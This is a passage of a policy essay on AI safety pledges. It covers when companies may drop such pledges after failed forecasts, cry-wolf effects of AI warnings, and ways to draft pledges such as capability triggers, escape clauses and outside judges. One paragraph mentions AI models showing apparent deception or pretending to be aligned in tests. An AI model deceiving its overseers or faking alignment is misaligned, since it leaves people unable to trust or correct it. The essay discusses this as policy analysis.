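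Some philosophers compare such pledges to oaths. Kyle Fruh argues that an oath can bind without being owed to any particular person. If a safety pledge is like that, the lack of a recipient doesn't free the company from its pledge, but it does mean that nobody can release the company from it.

David Hume argued that promises make sense only within a human convention, which people support because everyone gains from being able to trust one another. John Rawls added that anyone who has taken advantage of a just practice must in fairness follow its rules, and that the rule of promising allows for "excusing conditions". On this view, whether a failed forecast excuses someone from a promise depends on the rules of the practice. AI safety pledges are only a few years old, and participants haven't agreed on what counts as an excuse.

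Scanlon argued against conventionalists that breaking a promise to a friend wrongs the friend, not everyone who uses promises. This objection is weaker for a pledge to the public, because the people let down are largely the same people who need such pledges to be believable.

Act utilitarians judge each action by its consequences, so a past promise has no weight of its own. Step 5 is most plausible on this view, though the disappointment and lost trust caused by breaking a promise still count against doing so. D. H. Hodgson argued that if everyone knew a promisor would simply do whatever seemed best at the time, the promise would give them no extra reason to expect the promised act. A company that openly accepted the argument for release would therefore only be announcing its present intentions when it made a pledge, which it could do without promising.

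### The case for holding firm

A pledge earns trust only if its maker keeps it even when doing so seems to go against its interests, since nobody needs a company to promise to do what already suits it. In economics, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) made this argument precise. It showed that a government that always chooses the best action for the moment can end up with worse results than one that follows a rule. The line of research it opened earned them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*.

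One of their examples is a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody build. Suppose that living there is worth $1 million more to a group of families than living elsewhere, that floods would do an expected $20 million of damage to their houses, and that the government could prevent the damage with a $5 million levee. Once the houses exist, it makes sense for the government to spend $5 million to save $20 million. The families can predict this, so they build, and society is $4 million worse off. If they were sure that the government would never build a levee, they would live elsewhere.

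The government's problem in this example is timing, not factual error or short-sightedness. In the two-period version of the model, people choose their first action, *x*₁, partly by predicting the government's later policy, *π*₂. By the second period, *x*₁ has already happened, so a government choosing the best *π*₂ ignores how people's predictions of that policy affected *x*₁. A government that could bind itself in advance would take that effect into account.

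Even a well-chosen pledge can look like a mistake when the time comes to keep it, because the benefits came earlier, when other people acted on the expectation that the company would keep it, and the burden comes now. A company that treats this burden as evidence that the pledge was wrong will therefore release itself from good pledges as well as bad ones.

Joseph Raz holds that a promise gives its maker a reason to act and also a reason to disregard most of the considerations against acting. If the point of a promise to pause is to resist commercial pressure, its maker should disregard the fact that rivals are gaining customers. A few reasons could still be strong enough to override the promise, such as evidence that keeping it would get people killed.

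In Kydland and Prescott's result, discretion does no damage if expectations about later policy don't influence what people do earlier, which helps Anthropic somewhat. Rivals mostly hadn't copied the promise to pause while it was in force, so the expectation that Anthropic would keep it seems to have affected them little. But that expectation probably had some effect on the people Anthropic was recruiting and on critics deciding how hard to press for laws, so the argument against discretion still applies to them.

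### When keeping a pledge does harm

The argument for rules supports only good rules, since firmly keeping a badly chosen pledge means reliably doing the wrong thing. Suppose a company promises never to release a model that finds flaws in software, because it expects the model to help attackers more than defenders. A year later, attackers have equally good models from elsewhere. The promise now does little to stop them, but it still keeps a useful tool from hospitals and small businesses.

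Keeping the promise in that case hurts people who never asked for it. That matters more than a loss to the company, because a company that makes a pledge is offering to accept losses of its own. Lost revenue is therefore a poor reason to release the company from its pledge, but serious harm to outsiders is a good one. On Scanlon's account, such harm could plausibly count as a special justification for breaking the promise.

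Harm to a company's business and harm to the world often coincide, as Karnofsky thought they would if Anthropic paused alone. He may have been right, but a company in that position has a strong motive to believe that what would hurt its business would also hurt the world.

### The flat on Pall Mall

Courts have long released people from agreements when forecasts fail, but only in narrow circumstances. Their rules don't apply directly to AI pledges. English courts, for instance, traditionally don't enforce a promise for which nobody gave anything in return. But judges have had to decide when a shared expectation was part of a bargain, and the second premise raises the same difficulty.

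The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *Krell v. Henry* (1903). In June 1902, C. S. Henry agreed to pay £75 to use Paul Krell's flat on Pall Mall during the daytime on two days when the King's coronation processions were due to pass. Henry paid a £25 deposit. The King fell seriously ill, the processions didn't take place on those days, and Henry refused to pay the other £50.

The written agreement didn't mention the coronation, and the flat was still usable. Krell's lawyers argued that Henry had accepted the risk when he took the rooms and could have protected himself by adding a clause, but the judges sided with Henry. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams looked at circumstances that both parties had recognised, including the notice in Krell's window advertising a view of the processions, and concluded that both had treated the processions as the foundation of the contract. He also thought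 that neither could reasonably have had the cancellation in mind.

To show the limits of this reasoning, he considered a cab hired at a high price to go to Epsom on Derby Day. If the race were called off, the passenger would still owe the fare. Seeing the race was the passenger's purpose, but it wasn't the foundation of the contract, because any other cab would have served that purpose as well.

The King's illness also led to *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton*. Hutton had hired a boat to take people to see a royal naval review and tour the fleet. The review was cancelled, but the fleet remained at Spithead. The contract still bound Hutton because the review was part of his purpose but not the foundation of the agreement. A failed forecast can therefore release a party only if both sides based the agreement on it.

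### Treaties and the dams on the Danube

Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO (1980)), a state can leave a treaty because of changed circumstances only if the change is fundamental and the parties didn't foresee it. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do under the treaty.

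Even then, a state can't rely on a change caused by its own breach of the treaty, or of another international obligation it owed to the other parties. It also can't use the article to escape a treaty that sets a boundary. Under Article 65, it must tell the other parties what it proposes and why, and normally wait at least three months. If one of them objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one within twelve months of the objection, any of them can start a conciliation procedure, although the conciliators' report isn't binding.

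The International Court of Justice's *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* shows how strictly judges apply these conditions. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water, and in May 1992 it gave six days' notice of ending the treaty. By then communism had collapsed in both countries, the project looked less profitable, and scientists knew more about its possible effects on the river.

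In 1997 the judges ruled that none of this was a fundamental change of circumstances. They found that the political system of 1977 wasn't closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose of producing power, controlling floods and improving navigation, and that the fall in expected profit wasn't large enough to transform the parties' obligations. They also found that new environmental knowledge wasn't completely unforeseen, because the treaty's articles on water quality and nature let the parties take account of it.

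Hungary also pleaded necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The judges accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but held that uncertainty about the effects of the dams didn't establish such a danger. Hungary had other remedies, such as treating the river water, even if they cost more. The judges added that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions, and that Hungary had helped bring about the situation.

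The court also ruled that necessity could never have ended the treaty. Necessity can excuse a state for not performing its duty while the emergency lasts, but the treaty continues to exist and the duty resumes afterwards. This is a useful model for a pledge based on a forecast that may only have been early. In its press release on the case, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the court stated that the treaty was still in force, that both countries had broken their obligations, and that each had to compensate the other for the damage it had caused.

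### Anthropic's revision under these tests

Anthropic's promise to pause was not a contract or a treaty, so the legal tests can only show how strong the company's excuse would look to a strict judge.

| Condition | Did Anthropic meet it in February 2026? |
|---|---|
| Both sides treated help from rivals and governments as the foundation of the promise (*Krell*) | Probably not. The 2023 text didn't make the promise depend on such help, and staff told people that it bound the company |
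| The help was an essential basis of consent (Article 62) | Arguably, for the strictest precautions, which one company could hardly take alone |
| Nobody foresaw that it might not come | No. METR had suggested an exception for careless rivals in its first article on such policies, and Anthropic later adopted one |
| The change radically transformed what remained to be done | Arguably. Karnofsky thought the promise could now mean a pause of years |
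| The change didn't result from the promisor's own breach | Yes, as far as anyone has shown |
| The other side had notice and a chance to object | Staff did, for about a year. The public didn't |
| The danger in keeping the promise was already present (necessity) | No. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" |

The last row is the most damaging, because Anthropic ended its promise before the promise required a pause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company had to invoke its exception, and granted that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff needed to know which safety work to do in the meantime. That is a sensible reason to change internal plans, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the public promise at the same time.

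Critics could also cite the judges' finding that Hungary had contributed to its own emergency. If the promise weakened the case for strict laws, which Thomas disputed, the company contributed slightly to the inaction it later gave as a reason. But this wouldn't be a breach under Article 62, so the argument is much weaker than the one about timing.

Theories of promising divide in a similar way. An act utilitarian would approve of the revision if Anthropic was right that pausing alone would help nobody. On Owens's view, the company needed to be released from its promise and never asked to be. On Scanlon's, it needed a justification strong enough to outweigh the assurance its staff had given. The argument about careless rivals might be strong enough, but mainly for the highest safety levels, where pausing had the greatest drawbacks. The case for suspending the promise at those levels is much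 stronger than the case for abolishing it.

Someone released from a promise owes nothing more, but someone who breaks a promise for a good reason may still owe an explanation, an apology or some repair. This distinction explains how Habryka can hold that Anthropic was right to drop the promise but should still answer for having made it. The exception in Anthropic's earlier policy came close to recognising such an obligation, because it required the company to admit its own contribution to the danger.

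### Who decides that the reason has failed

Anthropic judged for itself that its forecast had failed. This matters even if the promisor is honest. In an invented example, pledges have become hard to keep in 100 cases, and the premise has failed in 30 of them. The promisor correctly identifies 27 of the 30. But because it wants to be released, it also declares failure in 35 of the 70 cases where the premise still holds, so 35 of its 62 declarations are wrong.

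The promisor releases itself 62 times, and 35 of those releases (56 percent) are wrong. An outside judge who recognises the same 27 real failures but declares only 7 false ones grants 34 releases, of which 21 percent are wrong. The share of wrong releases is lower only because the judge declares fewer false failures.

The result also depends on how often premises really fail. The following figures keep each party's error rates the same.

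| Cases in which the premise has truly failed | Wrong releases, promisor judging | Wrong releases, outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 83% | 50% |
| 30 in 100 | 56% | 21% |
| 60 in 100 | 27% | 7% |

If forecasts about AI fail as often as critics of these pledges believe, letting whoever made a pledge judge whether its premise has failed is less of a problem than it first appears. If most premises hold up instead, even a fairly careful outsider will release people from many pledges that should still bind.

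In the same example, a promisor that never gives up a pledge wrongly keeps 30. The one that judges for itself makes 38 mistakes, 35 by dropping a sound pledge and 3 by keeping a pointless one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it would do better to keep every pledge. Judging for itself is better only if wrongly keeping a pledge does at least 1.3 times as much harm as wrongly dropping one (35 ÷ 27).

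The outside judge makes only 10 mistakes, though a real one would probably miss more failures, because companies keep much of the evidence to themselves. If the judge recognised only 15 of the 30 failures and still made 7 false declarations, it would make 22 mistakes, fewer than either the promisor who never yields or the one who decides alone.

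## Whether failed warnings make later ones less believed

If a company warns that a model is dangerous and no harm follows, people may take less notice of its next warning, even if it has dropped the pledge that came with the first. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, or false-alarm effect.

The claim is that when an alarming forecast behind an AI pledge fails, people believe the next warning less than they would have without the first. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what people would have believed if the first warning had never been made. In the case of GPT-2 and Claude Mythos, the doubt would also have to spread from one company to another, since OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos.

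Whether failed warnings make later ones less believed may depend on the audience. Most of the public learns of AI warnings from headlines and can't check them. Experts can examine the evidence for a new warning, so they have less need to rely on the warner's record. Policymakers get private briefings, and voters may blame them for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right.

### Tornado warnings

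The best field evidence comes from weather forecasting, because forecasters issue many warnings and record what happens. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in US areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that turned out false). They used a regression to hold other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. But they did not observe who took shelter, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the regression missed.

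For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in counties that had just had a tornado or a warning and asked what they had done. The calls covered 17 events between 2008 and 2010. People were less likely to act in counties with more false alarms. A false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with an estimated 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action, and 39 percent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

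Yet most respondents thought false alarms were rare. About 65 percent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas had been false. The rate people perceived didn't predict whether they acted. Perhaps people lose the habit of responding without forming a view of the forecasters. Or the county ratio may reflect some other difference between counties, a serious possibility with only 17 events to compare. Only 11 percent of the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

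A later survey in the southeastern United States, reported in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to shelter. Most older studies also found little or no effect. Trainor and colleagues list studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found none.

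The field evidence that failed warnings make later ones less believed is mixed, and the casualty figures are probably the best reason to think the effect is real. The evidence also comes from people who hear the same kind of warning from the same source year after year. An AI company may issue one alarming forecast in several years, which gives people far fewer chances to learn to ignore its warnings.

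### A laboratory test

An experiment can vary the false alarms while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer aid advised salting whenever the chance of frost reached a set level, which differed between groups. LeClerc analysed the decisions of 354 students, who made 60 each.

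| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salting | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Average trust (1–6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means the advice made no difference compared with a group that had none. As false alarms fell, trust rose by nearly half a standard deviation between the first row and the last. Compliance rose too, but fell back in the last row, where the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. LeClerc suggests that these misses made people less willing to follow the advice.

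The differences between neighbouring groups were small. Among students who saw only the advice, trust, compliance and the quality of decisions did not differ significantly between the 20 and 30 percent levels. Telling students the actual chance of frost had a larger effect than this change in level, raising compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 at the 20 percent level.

An earlier experiment in LeClerc's series is more worrying for AI companies. Students who first received a run of poor forecasts trusted the later, better ones less, and their trust didn't recover. But the students were judging an anonymous source that could only offer more forecasts of the same kind, whereas a company can show its evidence.

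### Near misses

People distinguish between kinds of failed warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 percent described a warning given without good reason, and a few of them thought the forecasters had lied.

The distinction makes sense because a near miss is evidence that the danger was real. For example, a listener might think a warner is equally likely to be careful or careless. The invented figures below show how often each kind of warner's alarms end in harm, a near miss or nothing.

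| Outcome of the first warning | Careful warner | Careless warner | Listener's belief in the next warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 50% | 10% | 43% |
| Near miss | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Nothing | 20% | 80% | 18% |

A listener might give a first warning a 30 percent chance of coming true. A near miss should raise that estimate for the next warning and an uneventful outcome should lower it, so some discounting is reasonable. Discounting becomes a mistake when the listener treats a near miss as if nothing had happened, or discounts much further than the record justifies. A near miss can also wrongly lower the estimate if people who escaped harm conclude that they were never in danger.

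People who think GPT-2 was nearly able to write usable propaganda will see OpenAI's warning about it as a few years early, while those who think OpenAI wanted publicity will see it as baseless.

### GPT-2 as an argument against Mythos

Several writers, most directly the psychologist Gary Marcus, used GPT-2 in 2026 to cast doubt on Anthropic's warning about Mythos. Two months after restricting the model, Anthropic put a version with added safeguards on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called this an old routine: "Scare, hype, release." He pointed out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had helped announce GPT-2 at OpenAI before they moved to Anthropic, which is a fair reason to apply some of the doubt about OpenAI's warnings to Anthropic's.

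Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quoted Brian Phillips of the Ringer, who called "too dangerous to release" a move that "the industry has pulled before". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* made the same comparison but noted that Anthropic had real evidence this time, because Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers.

Both Marcus and The Decoder attributed the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, which had said only that it wasn't sure. People can therefore hold a company to a stronger warning than the one it gave. In the tornado surveys, people's memories also differed from the actual record, but they remembered fewer failures than had occurred.

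These articles show that critics now cite GPT-2 to argue against later warnings, but not that GPT-2 changed anyone's mind. Marcus also cited the rise in Anthropic's valuation, and a reader who distrusts the company's motives might have dismissed the warning without hearing of GPT-2. An eventual release with safeguards also doesn't show that the first decision was a bluff, since giving defenders time to fix flaws is a good reason to wait two months.

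The argument can also be applied too broadly. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign Pull the Plug, dismissed an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years. Jones listed earlier alarms about jobs and "unimaginable risks", along with Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear in two years. A few uneventful years can't refute a 10 percent chance over ten years, and the spam prediction was a promise rather than a warning. Jones's complaint that journalists repeat such percentages without asking for evidence is better founded.

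In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) gave another explanation for public scepticism. He thought that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, the period that began with the pause letter. In his view, they used religious-sounding language and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which made a backlash inevitable. If he is right, exaggerated warnings lose credibility even before their forecasts fail. He has an obvious interest in separating his own warnings from theirs.

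Policymakers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that earlier failed warnings, such as those about GPT-2, had no large, lasting effect on their willingness to act on specific evidence. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that a new frontier model had since made officials reconsider, though its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about Mythos.

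### Why polls can't settle the question

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans surveyed were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Failed warnings are therefore unlikely to have left the public indifferent.

But the figure doesn't show how concerned people would have been without those failures. If failed warnings had lowered concern by 10 points while better models and news of real incidents raised it by 30, the poll would show only the net rise of 20. Repeating the poll every year wouldn't separate these effects, because the models and the warnings change at the same time.

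Concern about AI is also different from trust in the people who warn about it. Jones rejects the companies' extinction warnings but campaigns against AI because of other harms. Someone with those views might tell a pollster that AI worries them and still ignore Anthropic's next announcement. The poll also doesn't measure whether people would act on their concern, and in Trainor and colleagues' survey, belief and behaviour didn't match.

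### The cost of silence

If a company keeps quiet about a suspected danger to protect its credibility and harm follows, people also have good reason to doubt its later assurances and warnings. In September 2026, Amodei accused his own industry of something similar. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him in its headline as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks.

The weather research gives this argument some support. According to Trainor and colleagues, a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service. It also linked lower trust to a weaker response to hypothetical future warnings. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter warning times had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by accepting more of one error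 to reduce the other.

A company that cares only about being believed should warn when it expects to lose more trust by staying silent than by warning. If *p* is the chance of the disaster, *F* the trust lost through a false alarm, and *M* the trust lost by staying silent before a disaster, it should warn when *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). That threshold is 20 percent if silence before a disaster loses four times as much trust as a false alarm, and 50 percent if the two losses are equal. Nobody has measured either loss for AI companies. The calculation also leaves out the lives a warning might save, which would justify warning at much lower odds.

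### An experiment that could separate the effects

Researchers could measure both losses by randomly assigning people to read one of four histories of an invented AI company. The company would either warn or stay silent, and then either a model would cause serious harm or nothing bad would happen. Everyone would then read the same new warning, say how likely it is to be true, and decide whether to spend part of their payment on a precaution.

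The difference between the first two groups would show how much a false alarm reduces trust, and the difference between the other two would show how much silence does. A fifth group could read about a near miss. To detect a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 400 people per group, or 1,600 for the four main groups. They could easily recruit that many members of the public but not that many legislators, since Congress has only 535 members. With 64 people per group, researchers could detect an effect of half a standard deviation, so a study of legislative staff could rule out a large loss of trust but not a small one.

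A simpler experiment could test GPT-2's influence. Before reading Anthropic's evidence about Mythos, one group would read the headline claim that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, another would read what OpenAI actually wrote, and a third would read something unrelated. If only the first group became more sceptical, the cause would be the headlines, not OpenAI's decision to withhold the model.

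## Ways of writing pledges that allow for wrong forecasts

Nobody has run such experiments, so a company can't know how much trust it will lose if a forecast fails. But it can decide in advance what will happen to a pledge in that case, which avoids a later argument about what it promised. Seven drafting devices can help. Each has drawbacks, usually because it gives somebody a new decision that they could get wrong.

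### Stating the premise

The easiest way to allow for a wrong forecast is to state the forecast in the pledge, along with the evidence that would refute it. In February 2019 OpenAI could have written that it expected spammers or propagandists to start using a model like GPT-2 within a year of release, and that it would publish the full version if nobody had misused comparable public models by a certain date. Critics could then have checked the forecast instead of arguing about OpenAI's motives. Anthropic had even more to gain from stating its forecast. If its 2023 policy had listed help from governments as a premise, staff could hardly have told people that the promise to pause bound the company whether or not that help came.

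The evidence must be able to refute the forecast. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that people are misusing a model. If its monitoring has a 90 percent chance of detecting misuse, finding nothing lowers that estimate to 9 percent. If the monitoring has a 30 percent chance, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 41 percent. OpenAI's searches of public forums were probably even weaker evidence about governments.

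Stating a premise can also give a company a way out of its pledge. A company could write that its pledge assumes Congress will pass a safety law this year, knowing that Congress probably won't, and be free of the pledge by January. Stating only one of several purposes has a similar effect, because the pledge then seems to lapse when that purpose fails. A careful drafter would list every purpose and say which ones are enough on their own to keep the pledge in force.

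### An expiry date with renewal

A pledge can end on a set date unless its makers renew it. This suits forecasts about how fast AI will progress, since people who expected danger within a year must decide at the end of the year whether they still expect it. The 2023 pause letter set a minimum length for the pause but gave nobody the job of deciding whether to extend it. OpenAI handled this better with GPT-2 by setting a date for its next public discussion and keeping to it.

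A pledge that must be renewed can lapse through neglect. If it has an 80 percent chance of being renewed each year, it has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting through five renewals, even if the danger never changes. Renewal can also become a habit. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than forty years. Makers who have to publish fresh evidence each time are less likely to renew a pledge without thinking, but the extra work gives them more reason to let it lapse.

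### A trigger based on measured capability

Conditional commitments replace the date with an event. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky gives an example about chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his notes, he suggests that this person might have about $50,000, six months, and a college education but no relevant expertise, and that "substantial" might mean a chance above 10 percent.

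A developer whose model can give such advice may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it.

People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can accept the same commitment if it is triggered by a capability rather than a date. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect strict safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to do little more than testing. Such a trigger would have suited the pause letter, whose signatories had to guess which six months mattered. It could also have covered the Claude models that fell below California's compute threshold.

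Measuring the capability is harder. Developers can't run the decisive experiment, which would have novices build and release a real weapon, so they use substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks that copy the most difficult steps. Answering questions is easier than advising on a whole project, so a high score is weak evidence of the capability, as Anthropic found. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when tests show the capability is fairly near. But choosing the size of the buffer requires a forecast of how fast models will improve between tests.

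He also warns that these commitments suit a few distinct catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. They fit GPT-2 poorly because spam and fake news get worse gradually, and no test result would have shown OpenAI when to act.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause if AI showed apparent deception or pretended to be aligned. It argues that models have now met, or nearly met, all such conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. Deception in a contrived test may be less alarming than what a writer in 2020 would have pictured, so the condition could have been a bad trigger. But because nobody wrote the commitment down at the time, we can't easily tell whether researchers have learned that the behaviour is manageable or have just got used to it.

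Another objection is that a capability trigger lets everyone build right up to it. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for governments to adopt commitments that start when testers find a dangerous capability, and one response was to ask whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. A generous buffer partly answers this objection, but it also delays some models that would have been harmless.

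### The odds in OpenAI's Charter

The trigger in OpenAI's Charter is a better-than-even chance that a rival will build AGI within two years, so it can take effect before the rival succeeds. An offer of help would be of little use afterwards.

Whether the condition is met can depend on how OpenAI combines different estimates. Suppose it had asked five forecasters, who put the rival's chance at 30, 40, 45, 55 and 90 percent. The average is 52 percent, which meets the condition, but the median is 45 percent, which doesn't. The Charter has no rule for combining estimates, and it gives the figure only as what a typical condition "might be", so OpenAI could have accepted the odds and still declined to act.

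OpenAI would also have had to decide that the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and that it had come close to AGI before OpenAI had. When the leading companies are only months apart, evidence that one of them will probably succeed within two years is usually evidence that the others will too, so OpenAI could nearly always argue that the rival wasn't ahead. A better clause would name a panel, use the median of its forecasts and require the result to be published every year. That would settle how likely success within two years was for the purposes of the pledge, although OpenAI would still have to judge a competitor's values.

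### Updating by a named body

Drafters who doubt that a number will last can give someone the power to change it, as the EU did for its compute threshold. California's reviewers can only recommend a change. The best working model is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries can tighten its existing controls without ratifying a new agreement.

Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. The member countries can then adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. Six months after formal notice, the new limit binds every member, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only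 the countries that ratify it.

The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol knew about the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but not what caused it. They agreed that developed countries would halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by mid-1998. In March 1988 a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and that man-made chemicals were probably the main cause of the hole. In London in 1990, the member countries replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

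The forecast that halving CFCs would be enough proved wrong, and the members tightened the limits twice before the original deadline. The procedure was also faster than an amendment. The tighter limits from the London meeting took effect in March 1991, while an amendment from the same meeting, covering additional chemicals, did not take effect until August 1992.

The Montreal Protocol's approach may not work as well for AI. A tonne of a given CFC does about as much damage today as it did in 1987, whereas training with 10^26 operations produces a more capable model every year. Manufacturers could also find substitutes that cooled food without harming the ozone layer, but a model's most valuable ability may be the dangerous one, such as finding software flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

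The treaty's members also had strong reasons to stay in it. They restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and richer members paid for much of the change in poorer ones. AI companies and governments have no comparable agreement. Since the evidence on ozone kept getting worse, the treaty's members mostly had to decide how fast to tighten the limits. A body in charge of a compute threshold might need to lower it for one purpose and raise it for another, and scientists might disagree about those changes.

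### Escape clauses

Karnofsky thought careful companies might keep their commitments while careless ones raced ahead. He therefore suggested letting a company drop its commitments if someone who wasn't following the rules was "close to building more capable models than ours", and referred readers to METR for more detailed wording. By including such an escape clause, a company openly acknowledges that its pledge depends on a forecast about rivals.

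Anthropic's pledge had an exception for emergencies from the start, but GovAI shows that Anthropic later broadened it. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. By version 2, ordinary competition could trigger it.

When one company uses an escape clause, it can also allow others to use theirs. Suppose six companies make the same pledge, each may leave if any other breaks it, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping it if the others do. A company that keeps the pledge then has only a 59 percent chance that all five of its rivals will too. A company that uses the clause also has a motive to argue that its own model adds little to the danger, even when that isn't true. GovAI thought this motive was one reason it was better for Anthropic to drop its promise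 openly than to keep it and invoke the exception.

A narrower clause would reduce both problems. It could suspend only the duties that a rival's conduct had made pointless, require the company to publish its evidence, and restore those duties after six months unless the company made the case again. Under this clause, Anthropic's promise to pause could have stayed in force until a rival's conduct actually made it pointless. The drawback is that competitors would learn exactly what they had to do to release Anthropic from the promise.

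### An outside judge

A company that wants to be released from its pledge will tend to conclude that the premises have failed even when they haven't, so it can ask someone else to decide whether they have. The pledge should name that judge before anyone knows which answer will suit the company. It should also state the question the judge must answer, the deadline, and what follows from the answer.

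This approach fits Anthropic's case well, because an outsider could have used mostly laws and published policies to judge whether rivals and governments were taking similar steps. Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is much harder, because the outsider needs the company's own data and may not be able to publish it, as METR found.

Finding a judge is also difficult. Anthropic has argued that broad outside review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI answers that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. That seems right, but a new auditor with one large client may hesitate to offend it. Companies and their critics could borrow a method from commercial arbitration, in which each side picks one member of a panel and those two pick the third. The panel would decide more slowly than a chief executive,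 and it could still be wrong.

### Separating promises from requests

If in 2023 Anthropic had separated its own promises from its recommendations to the industry, as it later did in version 3.0, the strictest precautions would have been recommendations from the start, and fewer people would have mistaken them for promises.

The pause letter had no separate place for signatories' own promises. They asked every leading laboratory to stop but didn't have to say what they would do themselves if the others carried on. Elon Musk signed in March 2023 and announced his AI company, xAI, that July. A line for each signatory's own promise would have let readers see who was offering to give something up, though it wouldn't have prevented Musk from starting a company.

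A company that separates its own commitments from its recommendations for others can abuse the division by moving everything difficult into the recommendations. Protection against theft by hostile states now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations, and GovAI describes the company's own commitments as relatively modest. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could also have promised minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. These measures would be worth taking even if no rival copied them, which is a good test of whether a company should commit to something on its own.

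### Redrafting a compute threshold

A developer can easily tell whether its next model will fall under a rule that applies to "models trained with more than 10^26 operations". An invented redraft shows how allowing for wrong forecasts affects that simplicity.

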